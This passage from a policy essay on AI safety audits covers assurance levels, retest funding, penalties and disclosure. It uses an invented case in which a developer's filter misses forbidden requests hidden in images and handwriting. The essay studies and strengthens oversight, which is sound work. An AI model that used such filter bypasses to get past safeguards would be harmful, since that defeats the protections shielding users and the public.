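Researchers also disagree about what a finding should apply to. Kalkar and colleagues would limit it to a particular version and use of a system, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company. Suppose a filter fails because nobody tested it before launch. Repairing the filter fixes that version, but the company may launch the next version without testing its filter either. The evaluator should probably open two findings, one for the filter and one for the launch procedure.

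Brundage and colleagues also propose four "assurance levels", which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

| Level | Length | What the auditors can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Usually a few weeks | Test one system, relying heavily on what the company tells them |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Interview staff, read internal records and repeat some of the company's tests |
| 3. High | Several years | Examine any system or decision |
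| 4. Very high | Continuous | Detect deliberate deception |

When the proposal came out in January 2026, nobody could yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Level 1 may be enough to close a finding about a filter, which an outsider can test directly. If the finding is that staff ignore alarms, closing it would take at least level 2, because the evidence is in internal records. A public record that lists a finding as closed should therefore also give the level of the audit used to close it.

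The proposals also differ on how much the public should see. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every three months, including the recommendations a company hasn't addressed. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full findings to the company and an oversight body, and give the public a shorter statement of the scope, result and limitations. The public might then not learn which repair was overdue.

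### One finding, two outcomes

In this invented example, a developer called Alder sells a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. An evaluator finds that Alder's filter can't read text inside images. When testers upload photographs of 50 forbidden requests, the model answers 41 of them. The evaluator rates the finding serious and gives Alder 30 days to fix it.

| Day | Alder repairs the filter | Alder disputes the finding |
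|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator reports the failure | The evaluator reports the failure |
| 1 | Alder names an owner and turns off image uploads | Alder names an owner and turns off image uploads |
| 5 | Alder accepts the finding and publishes a plan | Alder says the 41 answers were harmless |
| 19 | Alder reports that the filter can read images | A panel decides that 36 of the answers were harmful |
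| 22 | The retest fails because handwritten requests get through | Alder makes no repair |
| 28 | A second retest succeeds, the finding closes and uploads return | Alder makes no repair |
| 30 | | The record changes to "overdue" and the finding goes to Alder's board |
| 45 | | The board hasn't acted, so the evaluator reports to the government |
| 88 | Alder releases a new model and the finding reopens for a retest | |

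In the first version, the retest on day 22 matters most. Alder believed it had fixed the filter, and its own tests used typed text. If Alder could have closed the finding itself, it would have turned image uploads back on with the handwriting problem still there. None of the 300 new images in the second retest got through, which rules out failure rates above about 1 percent for requests like these.

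The finding reopens on day 88 because the evidence came from a different model. This could happen often, since Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between new models at leading companies. *R-BED* would reduce the work by matching the check to the size of the change. A small patch might need only a quick review, while a new model would require another test.

In the second version, image uploads stay off during the dispute. Bodkin and colleagues have the same rule for appeals. Without this rule, Alder could keep uploads on for two more weeks by objecting to any finding, however weak the objection. The panel also helps Alder, since it rejects five of the evaluator's 41 examples and those rejections can be included in the public record.

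After day 45, the outcome depends on the law. The European Commission could evaluate the model itself and then order a fix, but most American officials could read the report and do little else. If the whole procedure is voluntary, Alder can turn image uploads back on whenever it likes, and the evaluator can only tell people that it did.

### Who pays for the retest?

A contract that ends when the evaluator delivers a report leaves no money for checking whether the company fixed the problems. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund, into which every frontier company would pay a fee based on the expected amount of work. An administrator independent of companies and evaluators would choose an evaluator for each job and pay it for reaching agreed milestones, regardless of its findings. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but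 it couldn't choose its own.

Part of the fund would be reserved for retests, second opinions and incident response. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this spending, so an evaluator couldn't stop someone else from checking its work.

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's safety reviews of new drugs, but they don't control those reviews. Kalkar and colleagues contrast this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. A voluntary fund would be less secure than a compulsory one. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its content decisions, but the board depends on Meta to add more.

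The retests needn't be expensive. If 50 serious findings a year each required a $500,000 retest (an invented figure), the total would be $25 million, which is small for an industry that spends billions on training models. Finding enough testers would be harder, because few people have the skills and many of those who do have close ties to the companies.

The other proposals are less definite about funding. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, but don't choose one. Charnock and colleagues accept voluntary agreements for now, as long as payment doesn't depend on the results. The experiment in Gujarat doesn't show whether a fund would work on its own.

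### Stop the model, or wait for a regulator?

The proposals differ on what should happen while a serious finding is still open. Bodkin and colleagues would pause every release that depends on the work that failed, including internal releases, until auditors had verified the fix. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, a certificate would lapse when it no longer reflected the facts. The company might then lose customers, but the model could stay on the market. Kalkar and colleagues call findings "evidence, not verdicts" and leave the decision to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers.

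A simple model shows what is at stake. Let v be the value that people lose each day the model is unavailable and s the number of days the company then takes to fix it. Let p be the chance that the finding is correct, h the expected daily harm if it is, and r the number of days a regulator takes to act. Stopping the model is better if

v × s < p × h × r.

Suppose, for illustration, that v is $2 million, s is 20 days, p is 0.8 and h is $500,000. Stopping the model costs $40 million. Leaving it on sale costs $12 million if the regulator acts in 30 days and $72 million if it takes 180. The two options cost the same at 100 days. Stopping the model can be right even though it does more good than harm each day, because the company would fix it much sooner than the regulator would act.

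The choice also affects how quickly the company makes the repair. It has a strong incentive to finish if its product is off the market, but if it can keep selling until a regulator acts, it benefits from prolonging the dispute.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. Experts disagree on basic facts about AI but still warn that it could cause human extinction, which the essay takes as a reason for caution. Stopping a model after a serious finding would return part of that burden to the company, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks companies should have to prove a model is safe even if no one has found a problem.

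Alder has to show only that one known attack no longer works. That is much easier than proving that its whole model is safe, which may be impossible.

The best rule is probably to block the model, or at least the dangerous feature, when a finding is severe and a second team has reproduced it. The delay is worth accepting because a catastrophe can't be undone. For less serious findings, a temporary restriction and a deadline should be enough.

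### When a fine costs less than a delay

Regulators often rely on fines, but a fine may be too small to make a company postpone a valuable release. The company profits from ignoring the finding if

q × F < d × m,

where q is the chance of a fine, F is its size, d is the number of days the repair would take and m is the daily profit from the model. The formula ignores lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation.

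Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day in profit and a repair would delay its release by 14 days. The delay would cost the company $140 million. If the company had a 50 percent chance of being fined for skipping the repair, the fine would have to exceed $280 million to make the repair the more profitable choice. California's maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which the model would earn in less than two and a half hours.

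Some customers would buy the model two weeks later, so the delay would cost less than that. Even if the company recovered three-quarters of the profit, it would still lose $35 million. When new models come out every two months, a two-week delay also uses up nearly a quarter of the time before the next one.

A single fine also costs less per day the longer the company waits. Spread over 100 days, a $280 million fine is $2.8 million a day. A penalty charged for each day of delay would avoid this if it exceeded the daily profit and the company expected to pay it. An order to stop selling the model has a similar effect because the company loses whatever the model would have earned, and nobody has to estimate the profit.

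### Refusing access and looking less hard

A company can avoid findings by keeping evaluators out. Bodkin and colleagues would pause work if the audit meeting didn't take place in time, imposing the same restrictions as for a failed audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence", so that a company couldn't pass by withholding documents.

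These rules help only once a company has agreed to an audit or the law requires one. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves them free to decline. A voluntary procedure with harsh consequences might attract only the companies that need it least. This is a good reason to make audits compulsory before making the consequences severe.

The procedure would also give companies another reason to search less thoroughly for problems themselves. Random checks by outsiders would make it riskier to do so. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that a 99 percent chance of catching a problem takes 17 random audits if it affects a quarter of the work and 90 if it affects 5 percent. Relatively few random checks can therefore reveal widespread neglect, but auditors need tips and other clues to find rarer problems.

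Employees are the best source of tips, and many will keep quiet if a finding could hurt their careers. Bodkin and colleagues propose keeping failed audits out of performance reviews. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewards for whistleblowers at the higher assurance levels. Longpre and Appel want researchers with no contract with the company to be able to report flaws anonymously, which would bring in findings even if the company's own testers ignored them.

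### Trivial and mistaken findings

Kalkar and colleagues rule out paying evaluators more for finding more, because that would give them a reason to report trivia. The standard form also helps, since a report that gives the failure rate and the steps to reproduce the failure lets the company quickly tell a real weakness from one strange answer.

Honest mistakes are a bigger problem for any rule that stops a model automatically. Suppose an evaluator tests 200 safeguards, of which 10 are broken. The test catches 90 percent of the broken ones and wrongly fails 5 percent of the 190 that work. On average, the evaluator will report 9 real problems and 9.5 false ones, so more than half of the findings will be wrong.

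If a second team with the same error rates independently checks those findings, 8.1 real problems and about 0.5 false alarms will remain. The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but loses about one real problem, so the evaluator shouldn't discard a finding just because another team couldn't reproduce it. The finding could stay open with a restriction while the teams work out why their results differ.

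Evaluators should also face consequences for poor work. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body review a sample of evaluations, including some chosen at random. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures would temporarily receive no new assignments. Some errors, though, will be the company's fault for giving the evaluator too little time or access.

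### Helping attackers and rewarding paperwork

A public list of unfixed flaws could help criminals. Longpre and Appel point out that an attack on one AI system often works on others, so publishing one too early can endanger the customers of several companies. They propose a coordination center that would pass each report to everyone who needed to act on it. The center would hold a large collection of working attacks, so it would need excellent security.

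The public record can disclose a finding without explaining the attack. Alder's entry could read "serious safeguard failure, due in 30 days" and leave out the images until the finding closed. That would be enough for a customer to ask questions and for a journalist to notice a missed deadline. If the deadline passed, the entry could list the finding as overdue and still omit the method.

The procedure could also turn into a paperwork exercise. Brundage and colleagues warn that people start working toward a measure once it becomes a target, and that rigid standards can lead auditors to tick boxes while missing real risks. A company could fix twenty easy findings, leave the one dangerous finding open, and truthfully report a 95 percent closure rate. The record should therefore show how long each serious finding has been open, instead of a single percentage.

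Retests are the best protection against fixes that exist only on paper, because Alder can't pass one by writing a policy about images. For some findings about company procedure, evaluators still rely mostly on documents. They can also interview staff and run unannounced drills, but a determined company may fool them for a while.

### What each party could do now

AI companies could adopt most of the procedure without waiting for a law. They could put owners, deadlines and temporary restrictions into their safety frameworks, and publish their responses to outside findings. Longpre and Appel also want companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow the testing rules, and to replace the usual email address with a proper system for reporting flaws. Anthropic fixed one of METR's findings within a day, but Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report describes no formal process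 that would have applied if the company had refused.

Before signing a contract, evaluators could ask for the right to retest and to publish each finding's status. They could also begin each new report with the findings still open from the last one, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. A small evaluator may lack the bargaining power to insist on these terms. A group of evaluators using the same contract would have more, since a developer would have fewer lenient evaluators to choose from.

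A bank or hospital that uses an AI model usually can't test it thoroughly, but it can ask whether any serious findings are overdue for a fix and include a right to terminate in its contract. One customer's threat to leave won't matter much to a developer with millions of users, and few AI customers have as much leverage over a developer as Gap had over its suppliers.

Insurers could charge more while the fix for a serious finding was overdue. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their coverage, while others sell special policies for it. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to the ordinary risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

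Governments are large customers too, and could refuse to buy a model with a serious finding that is overdue to be fixed. They could also name an office to receive reports from evaluators and protect the people who send them. A compulsory fund, binding arbitration and an automatic stop would generally need legislation. They would also need new institutions, because most of the bodies in Kalkar and colleagues' plan either don't exist yet or have no authority over AI evaluation.
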